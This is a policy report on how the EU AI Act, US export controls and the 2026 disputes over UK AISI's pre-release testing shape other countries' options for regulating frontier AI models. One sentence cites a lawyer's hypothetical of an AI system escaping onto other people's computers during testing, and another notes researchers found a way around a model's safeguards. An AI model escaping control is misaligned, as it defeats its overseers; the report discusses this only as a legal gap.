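The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act gives importers and distributors duties for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. The AI Office therefore has to deal directly with the developer, and a developer outside the EU must generally appoint an authorised representative there. A company that adapts another company's model takes on the provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A Swiss hospital that trains an American model further on its own records would usually not have these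 duties, though it might have others if it sold a medical product in the EU.

The rules also have gaps. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A developer that never offers a model in the EU and uses it only for research may have no duties under the Act. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that an accident during controlled testing could therefore fall outside the Act, even if the system escapes onto other people's computers. The AI Office can order a model off the European market but not the Canadian one.

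### The Code of Practice

Providers of the most advanced models have broad duties to evaluate them, including by simulated attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how to fulfil these duties. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models and one on safety and security for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

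Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing severe risks, tests each model before release and sends the AI Office a Model Report. The deadline for reporting a later incident depends on how serious it is. Companies that sign the Code can show compliance by following it, while others must show it in another way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing reduces paperwork and gives firms more legal certainty.

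Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The Commission's page now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

Since the Code is public, any government could use it. Canada could write the safety chapter into its own law, and most leading American developers would already have procedures to match. But the developers send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so Canadian officials would need either their own right to see the reports or an agreement with the office.

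### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began using its powers within a month of getting them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

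One set of requests, about safety, asked how developers secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate them and how developers monitor them after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

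That second set is evidence against a strong Brussels effect among smaller developers. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for more than a year, and over 30 companies had not met it, although some may have sold only older models, for which the deadline is 2027. The large developers had more to lose from a fine and more staff to write the documents, and most of them had signed the Code.

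If the answers to a request are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts from its scientific panel to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that developers who refuse face fines. The maximum fine is never below €15m, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so even a start-up with almost no sales could face a large penalty.

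These powers exceed those of any testing institute that relies on developers' goodwill. AISI, for example, had no right to see Mythos 5.1. The AI Office can demand access to a model placed on the EU market, although a developer that objected strongly enough could withdraw the model from Europe.

### Article 39 and Recital 127

Recognition would let a country do fewer checks of its own or spare its exporters the EU's checks. Article 39 of the Act provides for it. Foreign conformity assessment bodies "may be authorised to carry out the activities of notified bodies", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026. The article sets three limits on this authorisation.

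The foreign body must come from a country "with which the Union has concluded an agreement", so a laboratory in Toronto could not qualify without one. It would do the work of a notified body, testing against the EU's rules rather than Canada's. It must also meet the standards that Article 31 sets for European notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Here "equivalent" refers to the laboratory's compliance, so the clause does not give the Commission power to declare Canadian AI law equivalent to the Act.

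*Recital 127* bases the recognition of foreign test results on the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. It says the European Commission should "in particular pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements". Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation without creating duties. This one gives a clear political instruction, but it concerns only the results of conformity assessment.

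The Act defines conformity assessment narrowly, as the process of showing whether a high-risk AI system meets the requirements for such systems, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*. Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, while general-purpose models have their own chapter. An agreement under Article 39 could therefore let a Canadian laboratory certify software that reads X-rays for sale in Germany, but it could not cover GPT-6 Astra as a model, because no notified body issues a certificate for it.

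Even among high-risk systems, Article 39 will matter mainly for products such as medical devices and machinery. For most of the stand-alone uses the Act lists, including recruitment software, the maker assesses its own system, so there is no independent certification for a foreign body to carry out. The article has applied since August 2025, but the high-risk duties it supports have been postponed, which leaves some time to negotiate.

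Some products fall under both sets of rules. If a Canadian company built a diagnostic tool on an American frontier model, a recognised laboratory could certify the tool. The certificate would cover how well the tool reads scans, but not whether the underlying model helps people make weapons. The AI Office would still supervise the model's developer, and the tool might need to be checked again if the model changed.

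The Act as adopted in 2024 contains no equivalence clause for general-purpose models, and the amendments of 2026 left the core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that the law would probably lack such clauses and saw little prospect of the EU using it to make other countries adopt similar rules. The lack of an equivalence clause also protects smaller countries in one respect, because the Commission cannot threaten to withdraw an AI equivalence decision, as it did with the Swiss stock exchanges, if it has no power to grant one.

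### What a new agreement would have to contain

Recognition for frontier models would need a new agreement, which could start modestly by following the precedent for medicines. The EU and the United States accept the factual findings of each other's inspections of medicine factories but draw their own conclusions. An agreement between the AI Office and a testing institute such as AISI could work the same way if it settled the following points.

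1. The models it covers. A joint list that both sides can update would avoid having to agree on one threshold.
2. The testers. AISI is a government institute and not a notified body, so the agreement would have to name it or set criteria, such as independence from developers and enough qualified staff.
3. The contents of a test report, down to the version tested and the raw logs.
4. The use of the report. The AI Office could accept it as evidence that a developer has evaluated its model properly, and keep its own right to ask questions and run tests.
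5. Confidential evidence, and whether the developer must consent before one authority shows it to the other.
6. Deadlines for telling each other about incidents and about changes to a model.
7. How either side can reopen a finding or leave. A smaller country would want a notice period and a promise that disputes over unrelated matters will not end the arrangement.

A more ambitious agreement would treat developers that comply with Canadian law as complying with the AI Act. EU lawmakers would then have to accept another parliament's rules in their market. Britain could not offer such a deal, because it has no statute on frontier models for the EU to recognise.

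Sharing information would be easier. Article 78 of the Act as adopted lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, and it is not limited to high-risk systems. This might be more useful to Britain than recognition, because the AI Office can demand evidence and AISI has testers with years of experience. But some developers would resist giving the EU more than the law required if they knew their files might be shared with Britain.

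### Making European evidence cheap to reuse

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, proposes a route that needs no treaty. Christoph argues that the EU's influence will depend less on its prohibitions than on whether other regulators can reuse the evidence it collects. A developer that has to write a Model Report for Brussels can prepare it for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can also use. If the reusable version is cheaper than a separate file for each country, developers will choose it without any government having to copy the AI Act.

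Christoph wants every Model Report to include a standard summary of the version tested, how much access the evaluators had, how they got the best performance out of the model, the statistical tests they used and the dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then check whether the evaluation met its own standard and, if so, skip a duplicate test. Evaluators could still use different methods, which Christoph thinks is useful because one method may find a risk that another misses. Without a common format, a compliance team might have to prepare five different packages.

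Several obstacles remain. Evaluation methods are changing faster than standards bodies can write them down, and qualified evaluators are scarce. European standards bodies were still working on rules for high-risk systems, and that work mostly does not concern general-purpose models. The Commission had published an incident reporting form but had only partly defined which incidents are serious. Christoph urged the AI Office to publish a common template before enforcement began in August 2026 and to create a quick accreditation route for new evaluators.

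The cost argument is weaker for the largest developers than Christoph suggests. The Future Society estimates that a complete package costs about €1.4m, so even five would cost €7m, or about 0.35% of the cost of a €2bn model. OpenAI can afford that, so savings alone will not make it treat the European file as the default. Staff time before a release is scarcer than money, and a common summary would save some of it. Regulators would gain more, particularly in countries where only a handful of people can test a frontier model.

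Christoph accepts that the argument applies best to countries that import AI. A government that wants its own AI industry may prefer a domestic assurance system, even a more expensive one, because running the tests teaches its evaluators. Canada, with Cohere to supervise and universities to help, has some reason to choose this, and Britain has already paid for AISI. The extra cost may be reasonable if it produces evaluators who can find what a European evaluation missed. If the domestic system only repeats the European tests in a different format, the government gets little for its money beyond training. It could avoid that by accepting European summaries on weapons and hacking while testing models in its own languages itself, much the same split that would suit Canada and Britain.

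## What can a country demand when another state controls access to the models?

A country that relies on foreign evidence about a model also needs access to the model itself, and in 2026 the United States twice intervened to limit foreign access. In June it cut foreign users off from Anthropic's two newest models. In September it asked developers to keep new models from British testers. The British government now argues that a law forcing developers to accept testing could lead to Britain losing access to models. Any country that imports its AI has to decide whether that argument is right.

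### The June order

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it that day, saying he disliked parts of it and did not want to weaken the American position against China, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). The draft would have given federal agencies up to 90 days with a new model. The version he signed on 2 June allows 30, as Lennett notes.

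Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can voluntarily give the US government access to a model, subject to confidentiality and security conditions, before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

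The order does not define trusted partners or mention allied governments. Its examples of organisations that should get help with AI security are American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A foreign testing institute could at best be one of the "other" partners, after the US government.

The ban on licensing is also narrower than it first appears. It begins "Nothing in this section", so it only prevents officials from treating the voluntary review as a basis for compulsory permits. Another clause preserves all powers agencies hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Ten days later the department used that power to require a licence.

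### The export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. AISI had tested Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, alongside the US government and private testers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

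On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered any transfer of two Anthropic models to a foreign person anywhere, even an Anthropic employee. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls the measure the first export control on specific AI models.

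Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other public models could do the same things. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

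Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as their requests arrived. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough because the US order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that a selective block was impractical because customers share the same cloud service. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

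On 26 June the department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

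According to Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised US evaluators expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, Anthropic staff to work alongside them, and a large allocation of computing power. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick announced officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The announcement came four weeks after an order that disclaimed any power to require approval.

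Foreign customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, on terms that the US government and one company had agreed. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statute. The instability is an added problem for an importing country. If Congress had passed a law on when the government may withdraw a model, a British hospital or bank could at least have planned for it.

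### The dispute over AISI's access

By September Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" without AISI testing it first. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

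The request probably explains why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but the evidence is indirect. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and the company declined to comment. When it announced the model, Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners.

Even when an American review comes first, AISI can still test a model before release. Both governments worked on Fable 5 before its launch, and AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it came out. But if US agencies used all 30 days of their review and the developer released the model on day 31, British testers would have no time with it beforehand, and any fault that only they would have found would reach users.

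On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. American developers could now give AISI early access without going against the White House, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the change "a big win for the UK". The win was limited because the change returned the choice to developers and gave AISI no right of access. The published accounts do not explain why Washington changed its mind, so it is hard to say what other countries could learn from Britain's success.

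### The argument that a testing law would cost Britain its access

On Saturday 5 December the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, urged developers to let independent experts test their models. The next day, on BBC television, the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the government's case against compulsory testing. Asked whether the law could force developers to allow the tests, he replied that a legal step that lost Britain access to the frontier models "would be counterproductive", according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

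Reynolds argues that the most advanced AI work happens in the United States and, some time later, in China, so no other country can control it by passing a law. If compulsory testing led to the loss of the models, Britain would have rules but "no one to regulate", which he considers just as bad as having all the companies and no rules. He prefers preparing for the risks, working with partners and building "sovereign capability", meaning British firms that take part in AI. He told LBC (*UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*) that he did not think a global pause was possible, because the United States would have to join it, but he did not rule one out for ever.

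Reynolds did not say who would take the models away. A developer might leave because testing cost more than its British sales were worth. The US government might also stop the company from complying, and Reynolds's phrase "great power competition" suggests that he had governments in mind. A quick, confidential test could keep a developer in Britain but would not change a US security decision.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a different conclusion in September. According to Mondaq, it called existing law "patchy and confused" and recommended a new AI law that would cover a system's whole life and supply chain, provide for an independent oversight body and put AISI on a statutory footing. Liam Byrne, chair of the parliamentary business committee, is among the MPs who want dedicated AI safety laws. The Mondaq commentary argues that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 exposed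 the limits of voluntary testing.

Some of the companies that would have to comply want rules. OpenAI has called for AI-specific law in Britain, with a central role for AISI. In a June statement, Anthropic backed a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that it came from a fair and transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Firms often welcome regulation in general and resist the particular version they get, but neither company has said that any compulsory test would drive it out.

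The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, gave the strongest reason for testing before release when she told the Doha Forum on 5 December, "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). Anthropic did withdraw its two models in June, but a withdrawal cannot undo an attack that has already happened. Metreweli also said that the leading developers' commitment to human supervision "needs to be made concrete" (LBC, *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*).

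Metreweli did not ask for a British statute, however. She expected regulation to lag behind the technology and wanted people "not to wait to be compelled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. She added that no nation could make AI safe alone, which is close to Reynolds's view. She disagrees with him mostly about urgency. The human rights committee, by contrast, wants a different legal system.

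### Have binding rules cost the EU its access?

If binding rules drove developers away, the EU should have lost models that Britain kept. GovAI's study of 375 releases gives Reynolds some support. The researchers counted 68 cases in which a model reached the EU or Britain late or not at all, and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. Data protection law appeared to be the main cause, particularly its limits on training with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more trouble than text products.

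Britain's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, yet Britain had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because the EU enforces its rules more strictly and has been slower to issue guidance on how they apply to AI. How a regulator enforces a law and how quickly it explains the requirements may therefore affect access as much as whether the law exists.

The delays were seldom serious for the best models. The worst delay was for Claude 3 Opus, which reached European users of Anthropic's website 71 days late while it was the top-ranked model, though European programmers could build on it from the same day as Americans. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached either market late. Even so, John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, told Euronews that policymakers should weigh the risk that regulation delays access for their citizens.

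GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data stop before the AI Office could enforce the Act. Nobody yet knows how a developer would react to a compulsory test of an unreleased model, because the EU has not publicly tried one.

### Did Britain lose access without a law?

Britain had no law on frontier models in June or in September, and lost access both times.

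| Episode | EU: binding duties since August 2025 | Britain: voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, June 2026 | Lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The EU's cybersecurity agency got the older Mythos 5 | AISI got no access before release |

The June order cut off companies in both Germany and the UK from the models, although only Germany had binding rules. American users lost access too. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, regardless of other countries' laws. GovAI concluded that US national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation.

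These cases show that keeping testing voluntary does not guarantee access to the models, but they do not show that a testing law would be harmless. Britain had no such law in 2026, and Washington might object if it passed one.

In the formula for comparing options, q is the chance of losing access and A is what the access is worth. The part of q that comes from American security decisions is the same whether or not Britain legislates, so ministers comparing the two choices need to know how much a law would add to q. If three months without the newest models would cost Britain £2bn, and a testing law raised the yearly chance of this by two percentage points, the law's expected cost would be £40m a year. If it raised the chance by 20 points, the cost would be £400m. These figures are invented, and Reynolds offered none of his own.

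A may also be smaller than the phrase "losing access to frontier models" suggests. In June foreign users could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, so they lost only the improvement that Fable 5 offered over the next-best model. That might be a small inconvenience for a company writing routine software, but it could matter a great deal to a security team trying to fix flaws before attackers find them.

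### What a British law could and could not have done

Putting AISI on a statutory footing would not necessarily have secured it access to Mythos 5.1. A national testing law normally applies to companies that sell in the country, and in September Anthropic was not offering this model to British customers, so AISI would have had no sale to delay. A hostile user elsewhere could still have used the model to attack British systems, and the law would not have addressed that risk.

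The law would have more effect on models that developers sell in Britain, such as Fable 5. It could also subject a developer to competing demands from two governments. If Britain required a 30-day test before sale and the White House insisted on finishing its own 30-day test first, British users would get the model a month after Americans, assuming the company launched in the United States straight away. The EU has experienced similar delays, and a country might reasonably accept one for a model that was much more dangerous than the last.

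Google DeepMind is a partial exception to British dependence. It belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London, so British officials could visit its offices and question its staff without US government approval. Parliament would still have to give them the power to do this, and export controls could limit what the company could legally show them.

The British government has meanwhile taken a small step towards compulsion. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed rules will follow after consultation. Commentators disagree about how far the amendment reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power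 to inspect developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models. On this reading, an American developer could count as a critical supplier because a British energy company used its model.

Miller, in *Cyber security*, reads the amendment more narrowly, as a power to gather information after someone has lost control of an AI agent, which would exclude near misses. The minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what the clause would cover. On Smith's reading, ministers asked in October for something close to the power that Reynolds warned against in December. Miller's reading is that they asked for little more than an explanation after an accident, which is far less likely to make a developer leave.

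Some demands put access at much greater risk than others. The ranking below, from least to most risky, is a judgement based on the events of 2026.

| Demand | Who could refuse | Why access might suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The developer | Very little reason: a US task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents at home |
| Copies of safety files written for another regulator | The developer | Leaks become more likely as more governments hold the files |
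| Tests after release | The developer, if testers want the filters off | Some extra staff time, but no delay to the launch |
| Tests before release | The developer, or Washington through it | The US government may insist on going first |
| Approval before sale | The developer, by staying away | Every new version arrives late |

A country could make the first three demands without delaying any release. These demands would not address Metreweli's concern, because a test after release may come too late. Governments that share this concern have to accept some risk to their access to the models or find a way to reduce that risk.

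### What gives a country leverage

Market size is the EU's main advantage in dealing with companies, but it has much less effect on Washington. The Commerce Department imposed the June controls even though they stopped sales of Anthropic's two newest models everywhere, including the United States. The interests of European customers were unlikely to deter a government willing to accept that loss for an American company. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

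Testing skill is Britain's main advantage. Bloomberg described AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan, and the institute gives developers expert findings for free. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street offers the institute's help to companies and other countries and says AISI is due to publish proposals for new international standards.

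However, a good test result does not guarantee access. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, found both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 extraordinarily strong. They may have reached this view only after the department imposed the controls, but AISI had worked on the safeguards before the launch, and Britain still lost access to the model.

The advantage could also shrink. AISI is useful to Washington as long as it finds weaknesses that American testers miss, and Anthropic has now promised those testers staff and computing power that it has not publicly promised to Britain. Testers who see new models late, or only from outside, lose practice. Britain therefore has reason to use some of its influence to keep AISI's early access, even if that means getting less of what else it wants from the developers.

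A country with its own compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, would have something to use if a supplier cut it off. Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who argues that Britain could narrow the gap with the United States and China by building on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and greatly expanding its data centres.

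An open-weight model would have kept working through June. That protection takes years to build, though, and would be incomplete. The leading AI chips are also American designs, and the Commerce Department can control their export with the same kind of letter it sent to Anthropic. Compute helps protect a mid-sized country against losing access, but it gives the country little power to make a developer submit a new model for testing.

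Acting with others strengthens all of these. A developer might decide that it could do without Canada, but not without Canada, Britain and the EU at once, and one shared test would cost it less than three separate ones. In September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to work with partners such as Canada and Britain on evaluating models. Britain also plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on AI safety. Under the British cyber bill, the government would share information internationally only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

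Another order like the one in June would still cut off every member of a coalition at once. For protection, Britain, Canada and the EU could ask Washington for a standing licence that names their public testing institutes in advance, and for a promise of notice before any new controls take effect. There is a precedent for clearing named organisations, as the Commerce Department did so on 26 June, two weeks after restricting a model. American officials would want assurances about leaks in return, and might refuse. If they agreed, ordinary users abroad could still lose a model overnight, but their governments' testers could keep examining it and judge for themselves whether the order was justified.

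## How have the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada and others chosen?

By December 2026 the British and Swiss governments had both decided against copying the EU's AI Act, although close to half of each country's goods exports go to the EU. Neither has a law on frontier models. The British government wants other governments to agree on principles first, and the Swiss government is building its law on a human rights convention. Canada has also turned to other governments. Norway is set to adopt the AI Act because of a treaty it joined in 1994.

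### The British bill that has not arrived

In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed with several governments to submit frontier models for safety testing before release. The Labour Party promised to regulate such models in its 2024 election manifesto (NBC Los Angeles, *The UK wants to do its ‘own thing’ on AI regulation*). Its planned bill would have made the companies' agreement legally binding, according to Jackson (2025) in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would bring the law in within a year.

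In January 2025 Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, told CNBC that Britain should "do our own thing", and said developers were already voluntarily giving government testers access to their models. A month later, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the AI bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, asked the science minister whether American criticism of European regulation had caused the delay. The technology department replied that it still intended to legislate, was refining its proposals and would hold a consultation.

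The sources were anonymous, but their explanation fits two other decisions from that period. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, and the government took the word "safety" out of AISI's name. Waiting also had drawbacks for business. Chris Mooney, a commercial lawyer in London, told CNBC that clients found the British position uncertain and therefore unsatisfactory.

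### The spring 2026 plan to follow EU rules

In a lecture in March 2026 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, hinted that Britain would normally align with EU rules but might need autonomy in strategically important sectors, and singled out AI as a sector with enormous economic potential. Menon, in *Data mining exposes the tension between EU alignment and AI ambition*, warned against drifting between alignment and divergence but endorsed neither as such.

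Menon's example is text mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of text. Companies in the EU can generally do this for commercial purposes unless the copyright owner has opted out, while British law allows it only for non-commercial research. Ministers proposed a much broader exception in 2022, dropped it after protests from the creative industries, and have been consulting since. Menon argues that the uncertainty favours big companies, which can afford lawyers and private deals. Menon is a director at Public First, which researched text mining for Microsoft, a client with an interest in the issue, but EU and British law do differ on this point.

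In April the press obtained a government plan for a law that would let Britain adopt EU legislation without full parliamentary approval each time. According to *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules* (Chandler, 2026), the aim was something close to a single market with the EU. This would have been dynamic alignment, with ministers making the updates. If the plan had covered AI, a change such as the EU's summer postponement of its high-risk rules could have passed into British law quickly, but so could changes that most MPs opposed.

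People in the technology department briefed journalists against the plan, and gave several reasons.

They argued that Britain's "more laissez-faire approach" had attracted investment. British companies did raise £7.2bn in the first quarter of 2026, led by the AI company Nscale and the self-driving car firm Wayve, but light regulation was not necessarily the cause. Shehadi (2026) reports in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* that OpenAI shelved a planned British data centre in the same month as the leak because of high energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law.

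They also feared trouble with Washington. President Trump was threatening tariffs over Britain's 2% tax on large digital platforms, which raised £944m in 2025–26. One source said aligned countries find it hard to negotiate opt-outs. Another official warned that Britain could lose its "freedom to flex" between Brussels and Washington, according to City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation*.

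A third worry, that Britain would have to favour European suppliers in public contracts, was less well founded. Chandler points out that the main EU proposal on buying European goods excluded AI and other digital technologies from its list of strategic sectors.

These objections concern investment, trade and freedom of manoeuvre. None of the officials quoted argued that the AI Act would fail to make people in Britain safer, and the government would have to weigh any gain in safety against the drawbacks they described.

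In a speech on 28 April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called for reducing "over-dependencies" on foreign technology by backing British AI companies, and for working on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Other governments had become interested after AISI's tests showed that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall insisted that her plans would not weaken the UK's relationship with the United States, home to the five cloud companies that control about 70% of the world's AI compute.

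### "No intention" of aligning

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and wanted closer cooperation with Europe. In mid-November, however, his government said it had "no intention" of aligning with the AI Act and that the British priorities of public safety and economic growth would continue to guide its approach, according to Європейська правда's *Велика Британія "не має наміру" пристосовуватися до правил Євросоюзу щодо ШІ*, a Ukrainian report of a Bloomberg story. This answered the question raised in the spring as it applied to AI, though the government may decide differently on other goods.

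An official who spoke anonymously gave a more specific reason, fearing that if Britain adopted the EU's rules, Trump might stop AISI from testing models made by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Reynolds later argued similarly that a testing law could leave Britain without the models, but adopting the EU's rules is a different step, because Britain could adopt every rule in the AI Act without giving AISI any new power.

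The events of 2026 only partly support this fear. Washington asked developers to withhold models from AISI in September, when Britain had not aligned with any other regime, and reversed itself in October. The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 despite the AI Act. Neither case shows how Trump would react if an ally newly adopted European rules, and the tariff threat over the digital tax suggests that he could react strongly. After the October reversal, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident about access but said a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

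AISI's skill makes early access to American models valuable to Britain, so Washington can threaten to withdraw that access. A country without a testing institute has less to lose by adopting the EU's rules.

Narayan also declined to commit the government to a law on frontier models. On 20 November ministers replied to the human rights committee's call for comprehensive AI legislation by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs, that common international principles should come before any AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the cyber security bill, which lets ministers add some requirements, does not fully deal with AI. Two years after Kyle's promise, the government had no timetable for the law.

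### The UK–EU digital partnership

On the day ministers replied to the committee, Burnham was in Brussels for the second annual UK-EU summit. The leaders agreed to launch a digital partnership early in 2027. Paragraph 54 of their joint statement, quoted in techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, lists areas the partnership "could cover", including AI security and safety, quantum technology, digital wallets and online safety.

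The UK and EU have not settled the details of their partnership. ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reports that they also promised to work together while "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". The partnership is therefore close to the loosest arrangement available, in which each side keeps its own rules and the two exchange information. It would be a natural place for the confidentiality arrangement that the AI Office needs before it can share developers' files with AISI. Paragraph 54 does not commit either side to accept the other's tests.

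Britain accepted something closer to alignment in another part of the statement. Where the two sides agree to cooperate on a particular supply chain, Britain would ensure results "consistent with the relevant EU measures". The list of supply chains includes emerging technologies, and officials will review progress every four months. The leaders also agreed to cooperate on export controls and on early warning of supply disruptions. Early warning would help with a chip shortage that builds up over weeks, but it would have done little in June, when Anthropic itself had only 90 minutes' notice of the American order.

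techUK, which represents British technology companies, welcomed the partnership and asked for mutual recognition of digital identity credentials. It did not ask for recognition of AI safety tests. Its larger worry is the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would tighten the rules on who can supply European governments. techUK estimates that British firms could miss out on about £20bn of public contracts. This is a lobby group's estimate of the effect of a draft law, but the concern is a reasonable one. A British firm could meet every requirement of the AI Act and still lose a contract because of where it is based.

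### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, from the United States in December 2026. Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street lists four aims:

- people can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong, and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
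- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

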